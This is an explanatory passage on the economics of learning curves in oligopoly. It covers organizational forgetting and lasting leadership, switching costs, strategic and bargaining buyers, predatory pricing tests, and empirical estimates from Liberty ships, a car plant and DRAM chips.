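In Cabral's example, two laboratories trying to make a better superconductor each choose a ceramic material to test. Suppose one material has a 50% chance of working and the other 45%. If both laboratories test the same material, they succeed or fail together, so the gap stays the same. If the leader tests the better material and the laggard tests the weaker one, there is a 22.5% chance that only the laggard succeeds, which narrows the gap by a step, and a 27.5% chance that only the leader succeeds, which widens it by a step.

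A laggard that is far behind would gain more from moving closer than it would lose from falling further back, so it is willing to take slightly unfavourable odds. The leader would rather copy the laggard and keep its lead. Neither can let the other predict its choice, so both choose at random. The leader favours the better material and the laggard the weaker one, and on average the lead grows.

Cabral compares this to a sailing race between two boats, in which the boat in front copies the moves of the one behind. The main proof applies only when the leader is far enough ahead and the two lines of research are almost equally promising. If one line is much more promising, both firms choose it. Cabral suspects that the best strategy would be much more complicated with more than two firms.

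### When customers find it costly to switch

Loyal customers are a different kind of advantage from know-how, and they can make a leader less aggressive. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, model two firms whose customers find it costly to change supplier. New customers arrive each period and some old ones leave. In this model, switching costs raise prices and profits, and they make the market more attractive to an entrant even though the incumbent already has many committed customers.

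Athey and Schmutzler use this model as an example of decreasing dominance. Each firm charges old and new customers the same price, so a price cut that attracts new customers also lowers revenue from loyal ones. If the leader has 80 loyal customers and the laggard has 20, a price cut of 1 costs the leader 80 and the laggard only 20. A better position therefore makes further investment less attractive, which reverses one of the four conditions. The leader charges more and wins fewer of the new customers.

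Fabra and García (2012), in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, give a simple formula for the price difference. In their model, customers' tastes vary from period to period, and some customers switch in both directions. If switching costs a customer s/2, then in the one-period version

leader's price − laggard's price = (2/3) × s × (leader's share − 1/2)

With s = 0.3 and a leader that starts with 80% of customers, the leader charges 0.53 and its rival charges 0.47. The leader's share falls to 53%. At equal prices, the changes in taste would have lowered it to 59%, so the leader's higher price lowers it by another 6 percentage points.

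Unlike Beggs and Klemperer, Fabra and García find that switching costs lower prices in the long run, as long as the costs are small enough that some customers still switch. But in their model too, the larger firm charges more and gives up market share.

A firm that leads because of learning by doing may have both a lower cost and more loyal customers. If the leader's unit cost is lower by g, the same one-period calculation gives

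leader's price − laggard's price = [2s × (leader's share − 1/2) − g] / 3

With s = 0.3 and a share of 80%, the leader undercuts the laggard only if its cost advantage exceeds 0.18. That is more than a third of the 0.5 margin that two evenly matched firms would earn.

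## What changes when firms can also forget?

In the models so far, a firm keeps everything it learns, so a laggard that stays in business eventually reaches the bottom of its learning curve. Real firms also lose know-how when experienced staff leave, when a production line stands idle or when nobody records how a job was done. Economists call this organizational forgetting. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues add forgetting to Cabral and Riordan's model in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010) and find that it can keep one firm in front almost permanently.

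### The forgetting rate

Each firm has a level of know-how between 1 and 30, and a sale raises it by one. Unit cost starts at 10, falls along the usual curve until level 15, and then stays constant. As in the earlier examples, one buyer arrives per period, demand is logit with a scale of 1, and the discount factor is 1/1.05.

The new element is that a firm may also drop one level in any period. If f is the forgetting rate, a firm at level e forgets with probability

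1 − (1 − f)^e

It is as if each of the firm's e pieces of know-how had its own chance f of going missing, and the firm dropped a level whenever at least one did. A firm that makes a sale and forgets in the same period stays where it is. With a progress ratio of 0.85, the two forgetting rates discussed below give these chances:

| Level | Unit cost | Chance of forgetting, f = 0.0275 | Chance of forgetting, f = 0.08 |
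|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 3% | 8% |
| 2 | 8.50 | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 6.86 | 13% | 34% |
| 8 | 6.14 | 20% | 49% |
| 15 | 5.30 | 34% | 71% |
| 26 | 5.30 | 52% | 89% |

A firm at level 1 can't fall any lower, but forgetting can cancel what it would have learned from a sale. Levels above 15 don't reduce cost further. They protect a firm against forgetting, since a firm at level 20 can lose five levels without its cost rising.

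We might expect forgetting to narrow the gap between firms, because the more a firm knows, the more often it forgets. With f = 0.08, a firm has to win almost nine sales in ten to stay at level 26. For a firm that wins half of all sales, gains and losses of know-how balance at about level 8, or at about level 25 if f is 0.0275. If the two firms shared sales equally, both would drift toward that level, whichever started ahead.

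But the firms needn't share sales equally, and forgetting also changes the prices they set.

### Why forgetting can help the leader

The earlier one-step illustration shows the effect on prices. There, a firm's unit cost falls from 10 to 8.5 after its first sale, and the leader's discounted prize is tiny because it has nothing left to learn. Suppose that firms can now forget, with the probabilities for levels 1 and 2 given by the formula above. A firm at the lower cost can slip back to 10 in any period in which it doesn't make a sale. Solving for the equilibrium prices when one firm is ahead gives:

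| Forgetting rate | Leader's discounted prize | Laggard's discounted prize | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1.36 | 52% |
| 0.0275 | 0.22 | 1.28 | 54% |
| 0.08 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 57% |

Forgetting makes winning a sale less valuable to the laggard, which may soon lose what it learns, and more valuable to the leader. The leader's increase is larger than the laggard's decrease. If firms couldn't forget, the laggard could at most catch up. Because they can, a leader that loses a sale may also lose know-how and fall behind, so it cuts its price to avoid that.

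With f = 0.08, these leads still last only about 2.5 buyers on average, but new ones keep appearing, so one firm is ahead about 31% of the time in the long run. *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* (Deng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a market with only two levels of know-how, the leader is always more likely to win the next sale. It also notes that a leader can't entrench itself in such a market as it can with 30 levels, because the trailing firm may be one sale away from taking the lead.

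### What happens with thirty levels

Besanko and colleagues solve the full model by computer and measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they split the market evenly and 1 if one firm has all of it.

With a progress ratio of 0.85 and no forgetting, the firms descend the learning curve together. The index peaks at 0.52, which corresponds to a 60–40 split, and then returns to 0.5 as the laggard catches up.

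At a forgetting rate of 0.0275, the model has more than one equilibrium. In one, the firms end up even, while in another, one firm stays ahead. Costs, tastes and patience are the same in both, so only the pricing strategies differ.

At a forgetting rate of 0.08, one firm is typically at level 26 in the long run and the other at level 1, so the leader makes a unit for 5.30 and the laggard for 10. The laggard has the same costs as a firm that has never sold anything, though it may have sold many units over the years.

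Two kinds of price war explain these outcomes. One starts when the firms have similar know-how, and the other starts when a firm that is far behind begins to learn.

### The price war between near-equals

In the equilibrium with a lasting leader at a forgetting rate of 0.0275, both firms cut their prices sharply whenever their know-how is equal or nearly equal, because the next few sales will decide which of them leads. Once one firm is clearly ahead, both raise their prices.

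The laggard now has little to gain from cutting its price to close the gap. Each sale it won would bring the firms nearer to the range where prices collapse, and it would have to win the price war there before it gained much from catching up. It does better by staying behind and earning a reasonable margin. The leader has more at stake, because a few lost sales in a row would put it back in the price war, where it may lose its position. It therefore cuts its price as the laggard approaches.

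The lead is worth fighting for because it lasts, and it lasts because both firms expect another price war if the laggard comes close. The pricing rule leads to the same conclusion, since a price war between level firms lowers their combined earnings, which favours the leader's prize.

Forgetting makes this protection last. Without forgetting, every sale would move the laggard permanently closer to level 30, and the leader would eventually have no levels left to gain. With forgetting, a laggard with a steady minority of sales stops rising. At a forgetting rate of 0.0275, for instance, a firm that wins 40% of sales stops at about level 18, where it loses know-how as fast as it gains it.

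A laggard at level 18 has the same unit cost as the leader, because cost stops falling before that level. It is still at a disadvantage because it has less know-how in reserve and its rival will fight to stop it from building more. A lasting leader in this model therefore doesn't always have lower costs.

### The price war that keeps the laggard at the top of its curve

At the higher forgetting rate of 0.08, the leader can stop the laggard much earlier. If the leader is at level 26 and the laggard is at level 1, a sale usually moves the laggard to level 2 and cuts its unit cost from 10 to 8.50. This triggers a price war in which the leader charges so little that the laggard's chance of winning the next sale is 0.12, below its 0.15 chance of forgetting.

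If a firm wins a sale and forgets in the same period, its level doesn't change. The laggard therefore climbs to level 3 with a probability of about 0.10 and falls back to level 1 with a probability of about 0.14. Otherwise it stays at level 2 and faces the same odds again. Because it is more likely to slip back than to progress, the laggard gains little from reaching level 2 and has little reason to sell at a loss to get there. The leader can then charge a higher price while the laggard remains at level 1.

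With logit demand, a 12% chance of winning means the laggard charges about 2 more than the leader. If both firms were myopic, with costs unchanged, the laggard would win about 28% of the time and be about twice as likely to climb as to fall back. Looking ahead therefore helps the leader here, whereas it mostly helped the laggard in the earlier examples without forgetting.

Each new level is harder for the laggard to reach, because it forgets more often as it climbs. The table shows how many buyers it would take on average to go from level 1 to a higher level. For simplicity, it assumes that the laggard's chance of winning each buyer stays the same, although the actual chance varies with both firms' know-how.

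| Level to reach | 12% chance, no forgetting | 12% chance, f = 0.08 | 50% chance, no forgetting | 50% chance, f = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 31 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 33 | 263 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 58 | about 23,000 | 14 | 33 |

A laggard that wins 12% of sales and never forgets reaches level 8 after 58 buyers. With forgetting, it needs about 400 times as many. For a firm that wins half of all sales, forgetting somewhat more than doubles the wait. So when firms can forget, a modest disadvantage in winning sales can almost completely stop a laggard's progress instead of only delaying it.

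Besanko and colleagues calculate the average time it takes for the lead to change hands. In the equilibrium with a lasting leader at a forgetting rate of 0.0275, it takes 295 periods, and at 0.08 it takes 83,406. If a period is a month, these are about 25 years and almost 7,000 years.

One way to interpret the model's discount factor is to treat each period as a month. Deng and colleagues explain that the factor then fits a discount rate of 1% a month combined with a 96% chance that the industry survives each month. An industry with those odds would last only about two years on average, so even the shorter of the two times would be so long that the leader would almost certainly keep its position for as long as the industry existed.

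### Why the same market can end in different ways

Cabral and Riordan's basic model has exactly one equilibrium, but when firms can also forget, Besanko and colleagues find up to nine equilibria for a single combination of learning curve, tastes, discount factor and forgetting rate.

Without forgetting, know-how only increases, so one can solve the model backwards. Once both firms are at level 30, nothing can change, and their prices and values are easy to work out. Those values determine the prices in the states one sale earlier, and so on back to the start. Each step has only one solution, so the whole game has only one solution.

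With forgetting, there is no last state to solve backward from. Firms at levels 10 and 8 may move to 10 and 9 and later return. The right price at 10 and 8 therefore depends on the firms' values at 10 and 9, which depend on their prices at 10 and 8.

Even so, each state has only one pair of best prices once the firms' future values are given. Deng and colleagues show that the different equilibria must therefore come from different expectations about the future, and more than one expectation can turn out to be right. If both firms expect a price war when they are nearly level, the laggard has little reason to catch up, and the leader's position is valuable enough to fight for. If they expect normal prices there, the laggard gains more from catching up, and a lead is too short-lived to justify a war.

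Firms' ability to both gain and lose know-how isn't enough to produce several equilibria. Deng and colleagues prove that with two levels of know-how, there is only one symmetric equilibrium at any forgetting rate below 1. Like Besanko and colleagues, they use a computer method that traces how an equilibrium changes as the progress ratio or forgetting rate gradually changes. This method can miss some equilibria, so there might be more than nine.

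This makes it hard to predict who will dominate a market. Even with perfect measurements of costs, demand and forgetting, both an even split and a lasting leader could still be possible. A forecaster would also have to know what the firms expect of each other.

### Increasing dominance and actual dominance

Besanko and colleagues find that increasing dominance, where the leader always sets the lower price, is neither necessary nor sufficient for one firm to dominate in the long run.

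It isn't sufficient even without forgetting, as the one-step illustration showed. With forgetting, a leader's lead can shrink even when it has the lower price. Suppose f is 0.08, the leader is at level 10 and the laggard is at level 5. The leader then has a 57% chance of forgetting and the laggard a 34% chance. To keep the gap from shrinking on average, the leader has to win at least 61% of sales. If it wins 55%, the laggard catches up on average even though the leader's price is lower.

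Increasing dominance isn't necessary for a lasting lead either, because the definition covers every state in which one firm is ahead, including those that the firms rarely visit and those where the lead is safe. For example, a leader at level 30 might charge slightly more than a laggard at level 20, since both have a unit cost of 5.30 and the leader can't learn anything more. The laggard would then win slightly more than half of the sales, so increasing dominance wouldn't hold. But if a price war started whenever the gap fell to a few levels, and the leader usually won it, the same firm could stay ahead for a very long time.

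Besides which firm is cheaper today, it therefore matters how large the price gap is, how that gap compares with the difference in forgetting, and what the firms would do if the gap in know-how began to close.

### A single buyer who looks ahead

These results all assume that each buyer purchases once and ignores how the purchase affects later competition. Airlines, defence ministries and other large customers buy repeatedly, and they may pay extra today to keep a second supplier competitive.

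Lewis and Yildirim, in *Managing Dynamic Competition* (2002), study the opposite extreme, in which one long-lived buyer makes every purchase. Two suppliers learn by doing and never forget. Each also has a random cost that changes every period and that the buyer can't observe. The buyer weighs the leader's current cost advantage against the effect of today's choice on the future.

There is only one equilibrium, but the buyer's foresight may not be the reason. Cabral and Riordan's basic model also has only one equilibrium, and its buyers ignore the future.

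As the buyer and suppliers become extremely patient, the leader's advantage disappears, and each supplier wins half the time. Both will eventually reach the bottom of their learning curves, and the total cost of getting there is the same in any order, so the buyer picks whichever supplier has the lower random cost today. At ordinary levels of patience, the leader is more likely to win. If learning is strong enough compared with the random costs, the buyer ends up with a single supplier.

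In one of Lewis and Yildirim's examples, production cost falls from 8 to 6 in four equal steps, the random cost is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The effect of the buyer's foresight can be isolated by removing the future from their formula, so that the choice depends on current costs alone:

| Units sold by leader and laggard | Leader's cost advantage | Leader's chance if only current costs count | Leader's actual chance |
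|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 72% | 99.6% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 and 1 | 1.0 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 and 1 | 1.5 | 97% | 81% |

Once the laggard has made a sale, the buyer holds the leader back if it gets too far ahead. But when the leader has sold one unit and the laggard none, looking ahead makes the buyer much more likely to choose the leader, because moving one supplier down the learning curve quickly is worth more in total than keeping the two level. A second sale by the leader then shuts the laggard out completely. The buyer gets some compensation at the start, when both suppliers offer to sell below cost to win the lead.

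Lewis and Yildirim also ran a version of this market with MBA students, using three sellers. In one typical session, the buyer twice paid more than the lowest price to help a seller that was falling behind, but another seller still won the last four rounds.

### Several buyers who each look ahead a little

Most markets fall somewhere between having a single buyer and having countless small ones. Sweeting, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers*, model these markets by assuming that each buyer expects to receive some share of all future benefits to buyers. A share of 20%, for example, describes a market with five equal buyers, one of whom is chosen at random to make each purchase.

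In their main model, firms don't forget but can leave the market. With a progress ratio of 0.75 and buyers who ignore the future, the model has three equilibria. Two competitors stay in the market permanently in one, while the other two can end in monopoly. If each buyer expects to receive more than 14.2% of future benefits, as with about seven equal buyers, only the equilibrium with two lasting competitors remains.

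Such a small share is enough because, in the two equilibria that can end in monopoly, a laggard that has made one sale never leaves. A buyer can therefore secure future competition by buying from it once. Suppose that, in the more concentrated of the two equilibria, the leader has made two sales and the laggard none. At unchanged prices, raising the buyers' share from zero to 10% raises the laggard's chance of winning the next sale from about 3% to 31%. This gives the laggard more reason to stay and the leader less reason to sacrifice profit trying to drive it out.

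The threshold depends on the market. When products are closer substitutes, with a scale of tastes of 0.8 instead of 1, the single equilibrium appears only when each buyer expects to get about half of future benefits. The effect is also weaker when many buyers purchase only once. In a market with four forward-looking buyers and many one-time buyers, equilibria that can end in monopoly disappear only when the four make more than 79% of purchases.

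Buyers do not necessarily benefit from favouring the laggard. Doing so gives both firms less reason to fight for the lead, so early prices are higher. If the winner may become a monopolist, the two firms compete very hard at the start, and the low early prices can be worth more to buyers than the competition they lose later.

Sweeting and colleagues find that, for many progress ratios and forgetting rates, buyers need even less foresight to eliminate multiple equilibria in the model with forgetting than in the model with exit. One might expect buyers to have less influence when firms can forget, because a laggard may lose what it learns from a sale, whereas a purchase that keeps a laggard in business for good has a lasting effect. More foresight also tends to eliminate the equilibria with the most lopsided long-run outcomes, though for small groups of parameters it increases the number of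 equilibria.

A lasting leader at a forgetting rate of 0.0275 is therefore most plausible in a market with many small customers. A few large, regular customers could make one much less likely if they are willing to pay more now to preserve a rival supplier.

### Buyers who bargain

Large customers can also negotiate prices, whether or not they care about future competition. Deng and colleagues add bargaining to the model with forgetting. They measure buyers' power on a scale from 0, where sellers set the price, to 1, where price equals production cost. Across a wide range of progress ratios and forgetting rates, they find a single equilibrium whenever buyers' power is at least 0.25.

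That equilibrium can be more concentrated than the ones without bargaining. When the leader has a cost advantage, bargaining cuts its margin more than the laggard's, so the leader wins more often. It can then expect its lead to last longer, so it gains more from winning the current sale, while the laggard has less hope of catching up.

This happens mainly when firms forget slowly, at rates below about 0.03, where a lead would otherwise be fairly short. At much higher rates, a leader already expects to stay ahead for a long time, and stronger buyers mostly reduce the value of its position.

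## When can the leader drive the laggard out of the market?

In most of the models so far, the laggard stays in business however badly it does. If the laggard can leave, the leader has another reason to cut its price. It may sell at a loss until the laggard leaves, then raise its price.

### The older argument

Early models of competition on a learning curve include Spence's *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) and Fudenberg and Tirole's *Learning-By-Doing and Market Performance* (1983). Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988) argued that learning concentrates an industry, because the leader can keep undercutting its rivals until they cannot compete. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2012) point out in *The economics of predation* that this early literature mostly assumed identical products and demand that firms could predict exactly.

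Whether the products are identical matters a lot, as a change to the earlier one-step illustration shows. A firm's unit cost still falls from 10 to 8.5 after its first sale, but now every buyer takes the cheaper product.

Once both firms have made a sale, competition pushes the price down to 8.5 and neither earns anything. Catching up is therefore worth nothing to the laggard, so it won't sell for less than its current cost of 10. The leader charges just under 10, wins every sale and earns about 1.5 per period forever, which is worth 31.5. The laggard never makes the one sale it needs to catch up, whereas it won 48% of the time when tastes varied.

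Both firms know this at the start, so they compete for the first sale. A unit costs 10 to make, and being the leader from the next period on is worth 30 today, so each firm is willing to set a price as low as −20, paying the buyer 20 to take the unit.

The laggard never has to leave the market in this example, and its presence helps buyers by keeping the leader from charging more than 10. If staying open cost the laggard money, it would quit, and the leader could raise its price to the most that buyers would pay. In Cabral and Riordan's basic model, a firm left alone could charge any amount. A model with exit therefore needs either a price above which nobody buys or an alternative product that buyers can switch to.

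A price limit also matters when firms choose quantities. In the earlier example, where the price is 100 minus total output, a leader with a cost of 40 would charge 70 if it were alone. A laggard with a cost of 70 or more produces nothing, even if the leader isn't trying to exclude it.

### Adding a fixed cost

Now suppose that tastes vary again, as in the original one-step illustration, but each firm must pay 0.5 per period to stay open and no buyer will pay more than 12. A firm that leaves can't return. These numbers are illustrative.

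Two outcomes are now possible, depending on what the firms expect:

| | Both expect the laggard to stay | Both expect the laggard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the first sale | 10.57 | −48 |
| What the firm that loses the first sale does | Stays and catches up | Leaves |
| Long-run price | 10.50 | 12 |
| Each firm's value at the start | 9.14 | 0.50 |

If both firms expect the laggard to stay, the only change is that each pays its fixed cost. The laggard's ordinary profit of 0.93 per period easily covers its fixed cost of 0.5.

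If both firms expect the laggard to leave, the leader has much more to gain, because a monopoly would be worth 63 to it and an even split only 10.5. If the laggard stayed another period, the leader would charge about −2.6, and the laggard would have less than a 3% chance of winning the sale. The laggard's ordinary profit would be about 0.03, far less than its fixed cost, so it is right to leave.

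If the fixed cost is between 0.93 and 1, the laggard exits regardless of what the firms expect, even though two level firms could both cover the cost. The firm that makes the first sale therefore takes the whole market.

The possibility of exit turns a model of learning into a theory of predatory pricing. Other theories of predation often rely on a firm bluffing about its costs, building a reputation for toughness or exploiting a rival's trouble in raising money. Cabral and Riordan (1997) stress that a learning curve makes predation rational even when everyone has the same information. The learning curve also discourages new firms from entering after the laggard has left, because an entrant would have to start at the top of the curve, where costs are highest.

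### Why pricing below cost is a poor test

In the United States, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must prove that the price was below some measure of cost and that the defendant was likely enough to recover its losses later. The Supreme Court set out this standard in its 1993 *Brooke Group* decision. In an earlier case, it had described predatory pricing schemes as "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

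Cabral and Riordan call an action predatory if a different action would make the rival more likely to survive, and would also be more profitable if the rival's chance of survival were fixed. Under this definition, which does not refer to cost, a predatory action is profitable only because it may push the rival out.

In a two-period model, two firms each choose how much to produce, and each unit a firm makes in the first period lowers its cost in the second. Firm A is committed to staying in the market. Firm B learns after the first period what it would cost to stay open, and leaves if that cost is more than the profit it expects from staying.

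Two illustrative examples show why the price-cost comparison fails in both directions. In each, the price is 100 minus total output, the first-period unit cost is 50 and the discount factor is 0.9.

In the first example, neither firm can leave, and each unit a firm makes lowers its later unit cost by 0.9. Both firms make about 25.4 units, which lowers the price to 49.2. They sell below their current cost only because the experience cuts their next-period cost to about 27. So pricing below cost isn't necessarily predatory.

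In the second, each unit lowers later cost by only 0.2, and B's cost of staying open is equally likely to be anything from 200 to 400. The table compares the outcome with what would happen if A had to ignore its influence on B's exit:

| | A considers B's exit | A must ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| A's first-period output | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| B's first-period output | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| First-period price | 63.1 | 64.4 |
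| Chance that B leaves | 52% | 45% |

A's extra output is predatory by the definition above, but the price is still 13 above cost. So a price below cost isn't necessary for predation either.

Banning predation here would make consumers about 3% worse off over the two periods, because paying more in the first period would outweigh the lower risk of facing a monopoly. Cabral and Riordan show that a ban helps consumers if two conditions hold: B cuts its output by about as much as A expands, so that predation doesn't lower the early price, and B would probably have stayed if A hadn't tried to push it out.

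A court would find these conditions hard to verify, because a predator looks much like a firm that produces more simply because its costs are lower. A ban could also tempt B to produce less to make A's behaviour look predatory.

### Separating exit from efficiency

*The Economics of Predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2014) studies the same problem with many periods and firms that set prices. The model has the familiar 30 levels of know-how and no forgetting. Firms can enter at an average cost of 4.5 and leave for a scrap value averaging 1.5. Only the firm itself sees its scrap value, so its rival can't be sure when it will leave. Buyers can also choose an outside product priced at 10.

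With a progress ratio of 0.75, the model has three equilibria, one accommodative, one aggressive, and one in between. In the accommodative equilibrium, both firms charge 5.05 at the start, neither leaves the market, and both reach the bottom of the learning curve. In the aggressive one, both charge −34.78 at the start. The firm that wins the first sale then charges 0.08 for a unit that costs 7.50 to make. The laggard charges 3.63, has about a 3% chance of winning the next sale, and leaves with a probability of 22% per period until it wins one. The industry ends as a monopoly charging 8.54 about nine times in ten.

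To find the predatory part of a price cut, the authors start from the two motives described earlier. A firm's price is

cost + markup − advantage-building motive − h × advantage-denying motive

Here h is the chance that the rival makes the sale if the firm doesn't. It is close to 1 when few buyers choose the outside product. Each motive has a part that comes from changing the rival's chance of leaving this period. For the advantage-denying motive, this part is

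chance that the firm itself stays × increase in the rival's exit chance from denying it the sale × discount factor × gain from being alone

When the leader has made one sale, having the market to itself is worth about 31 more to it than sharing the market. Denying the laggard a sale keeps the laggard's chance of exit at 22% instead of letting it fall to about zero. The exit part is therefore about 0.22 × 0.952 × 31, or 6.5.

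Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019), in *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model*, give the full breakdown for the aggressive equilibrium. The main terms are:

| | Neither firm has sold | Leader has made one sale | Leader has finished learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's unit cost | 10.00 | 7.50 | 3.25 |
| Firm's price | −34.78 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
| Improving its own position | 39.45 | 4.27 | 0 |
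| Rival's exit, through own progress | 6.44 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Keeping the rival from improving | 0.93 | 32.93 | 35.71 |
| Rival's exit, through denying it a sale | 0.03 | 6.45 | 5.96 |

In the last two columns, the laggard still has no sales. At the start, the firms compete mainly to get ahead. Once one is ahead, it cuts its price mainly to keep the other from learning, even after the leader itself has nothing left to learn.

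The exit terms look small because they count only exit in the current period. But much of the 32.93 also depends on exit, since a laggard that fails to sell today may leave in a later period. In the accommodative equilibrium, where no firm leaves, the same term is only 1.96. It is therefore hard to separate efficiency from predation, even for an economist who knows every number in the model.

Aggressive equilibria are common in this model. With the other parameters at their baseline values, they appear at progress ratios up to 0.80, a range that includes many real learning curves. They are more likely when products are close substitutes and when firms receive a high payoff for exiting. They usually coexist with accommodative equilibria, as in the simple example with a fixed cost of 0.5.

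### What happens if firms must ignore the predatory part

Besanko and colleagues recalculate the model under three increasingly strict pricing rules. The first requires a firm to ignore how its price affects its rival's exit in the current period. The second requires it to ignore the whole advantage-denying motive. The third requires it to maximize current profit alone, which is close to banning prices below cost when products are nearly identical.

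These are the average results across a wide range of progress ratios and tastes:

| | No rule | Ignore rival's exit this period | Ignore all advantage-denying | Maximize current profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run Herfindahl index | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Long-run price | 6.71 | 6.43 | 5.89 | 5.92 |
| Long-run consumer surplus per period | 4.57 | 4.88 | 5.46 | 5.41 |
| Discounted consumer surplus | 123.6 | 122.1 | 121.3 | 70.0 |
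| Discounted total surplus | 156.5 | 156.7 | 157.6 | 142.0 |

Consumer surplus is what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, and total surplus adds the firms' gains. The discounted figures also cover the early price wars.

The narrowest rule reduces concentration and prices only slightly. Where the model has several equilibria, this rule eliminates about half of them, and the two stricter rules eliminate more than 95%. The eliminated equilibria tend to be the most concentrated. With a progress ratio of 0.75, all three equilibria remain under the narrowest rule, because the leader can still cut its price to stop the laggard from learning.

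All three rules help later buyers at the expense of early ones. The strictest rule is by far the worst for consumers as a group. It cuts their discounted surplus by more than 40% because it removes the incentive to sell cheaply in order to learn.

The middle rule gives the highest total surplus in the table, but only by about 0.7%. Besanko and colleagues concluded in their 2012 draft that rules aimed at the advantage-denying motive come closest to clearly benefiting both consumers and society. The published paper puts more weight on the trade-off between present and future buyers, and on how much the results vary by industry.

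### Why even a monopoly may waste little

The small differences in discounted total surplus suggest that intervening may gain little. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019), in *How Efficient Is Dynamic Competition?*, test this by comparing the outcome of the same model with that of an ideal planner, who sets prices and decides which firms enter and leave. They measure the surplus lost relative to the planner as a share of the most surplus the industry could add.

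The median loss is 7.8%, and the loss is below 20% for 92% of the parameter combinations tested. Picking the worst equilibrium for each combination raises the median only to 9.2%. At a progress ratio of 0.75, the loss is 4.5% in the accommodative equilibrium and 13.1% in the aggressive one.

The first reason is that a high price mostly moves money from buyers to the firm. In the aggressive equilibrium, the eventual monopolist charges 8.54 for a unit that costs 3.25. Compared with a price equal to cost, buyers lose about 5.1 per period, of which the firm gains about 4.3 as profit. The other 0.8 or so is wasted because roughly a fifth of buyers choose the outside product even though it costs more to make. Besanko and colleagues prove that for a monopolist that has finished learning, this waste is always less than the scale of tastes, which is 1 here. Aggressive equilibria arise mostly when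 that scale is small.

Buyers also receive most of the monopoly profit in advance, through the price war. In the aggressive equilibrium, consumers get about 98% of the discounted total surplus. If both firms are already in the market, the winner pays the first buyer 34.78 to take a unit, and that buyer alone gets about 44% of all the discounted consumer surplus.

Production may also be cheaper under a monopoly. At this progress ratio, the planner would run only one firm, because splitting sales slows learning. On average, a firm reaches the bottom of the learning curve after about 15 periods under the planner, 19 in the aggressive equilibrium and 38 in the accommodative one. Bringing a second firm down the curve would add about 24 in production costs, before discounting, while the extra variety would be worth only about 15 in present value. The price war wastes some set-up costs when two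 firms enter, but it usually determines quickly which firm will stay.

The accommodative equilibrium has a small loss for a different reason. More firms stay in the market than the planner would choose, but they give buyers more variety, which offsets part of the cost.

The price wars themselves usually do more good than harm. If firms ignored the future when setting prices, the loss would be at least as large in 80% of cases, and 1.8 times as large in the median case. Besanko and colleagues therefore see little to gain from regulating prices in such markets unless the regulator knows costs and demand in detail. They still support action against collusion and practices such as forcing customers into long exclusive contracts.

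Their measure counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar saved by a buyer, so the loss can be small even when buyers pay much more. In the long run, a buyer pays 8.54 if the laggard has left and 5.24 if both firms have stayed.

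## What does the evidence from aircraft, ships and chips show?

The models' predictions depend heavily on a few numbers. At a progress ratio of 0.85, a lead disappears if firms never forget but can last for centuries if they forget fast enough. Economists have estimated rates of learning and forgetting in a few industries with good records, mainly ships, aircraft and chips. They have also estimated spillovers, which occur when know-how gained by one firm also improves its rivals. The models described so far leave spillovers out.

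### Ships, cars and the problem of cause

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. The labour needed per ship fell sharply as the yards gained experience, and economists came to treat this as a leading example of learning by doing.

Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) corrects earlier estimates of learning, which had ignored capital and quality. The yards kept adding equipment, so each worker had more to work with, and some of the apparent gain came from hurried work that left hulls more likely to crack. With both corrections, the learning effect is smaller but still present.

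*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines a single car plant in much more detail. The plant makes nearly 200,000 cars a year, and its records show where defects arose along the line. Each tenfold increase in cumulative production halved the defect rate, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the research, *Learning by Doing*. That is about 19% fewer defects per doubling, close to the 20% fall in labour that Hirschmann reported for aircraft, although defects are only one part of cost.

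Chicago Booth reports that defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks and by only another 10% over the rest of the period. A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week, yet their defect rate was not high at the start. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers were important for discovering problems but did not retain most of what was learned. This fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work.

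### How steep is the curve for memory chips?

In a chip factory, learning mostly means wasting fewer chips. Up to 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, compared with less than 10% later. A fall from 90% to 10% gives nine times as many working chips from the same amount of silicon.

For years, the standard estimate was that a chip's cost fell by 28% with each doubling of output. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) traced this number back through a 1983 government report to a magazine article and a Commerce Department study. The department had compared average prices with total output, using data from an investment bank's newsletter.

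Prices can be misleading because they also fall when competitors arrive. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data either, but they did have quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. These covered seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. They assumed that firms choose quantities, which gives

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 means that a 1% price cut raises demand by 1.8%. "Cost" here is the current cost minus the future value of the experience gained, as in Cabral and Riordan's pricing rule. Under this formula, a monopolist charges 2.25 times its cost, and each of five equal firms charges 1.125 times. The price would therefore halve as four rivals entered, even if no firm learned anything.

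After allowing for this, Irwin and Klenow still find that cost falls by an average of 20% per doubling, a progress ratio of 0.80. They then check whether cost might simply be falling over time:

| Chip generation | Fall in cost per doubling | Fall per doubling, with a separate time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
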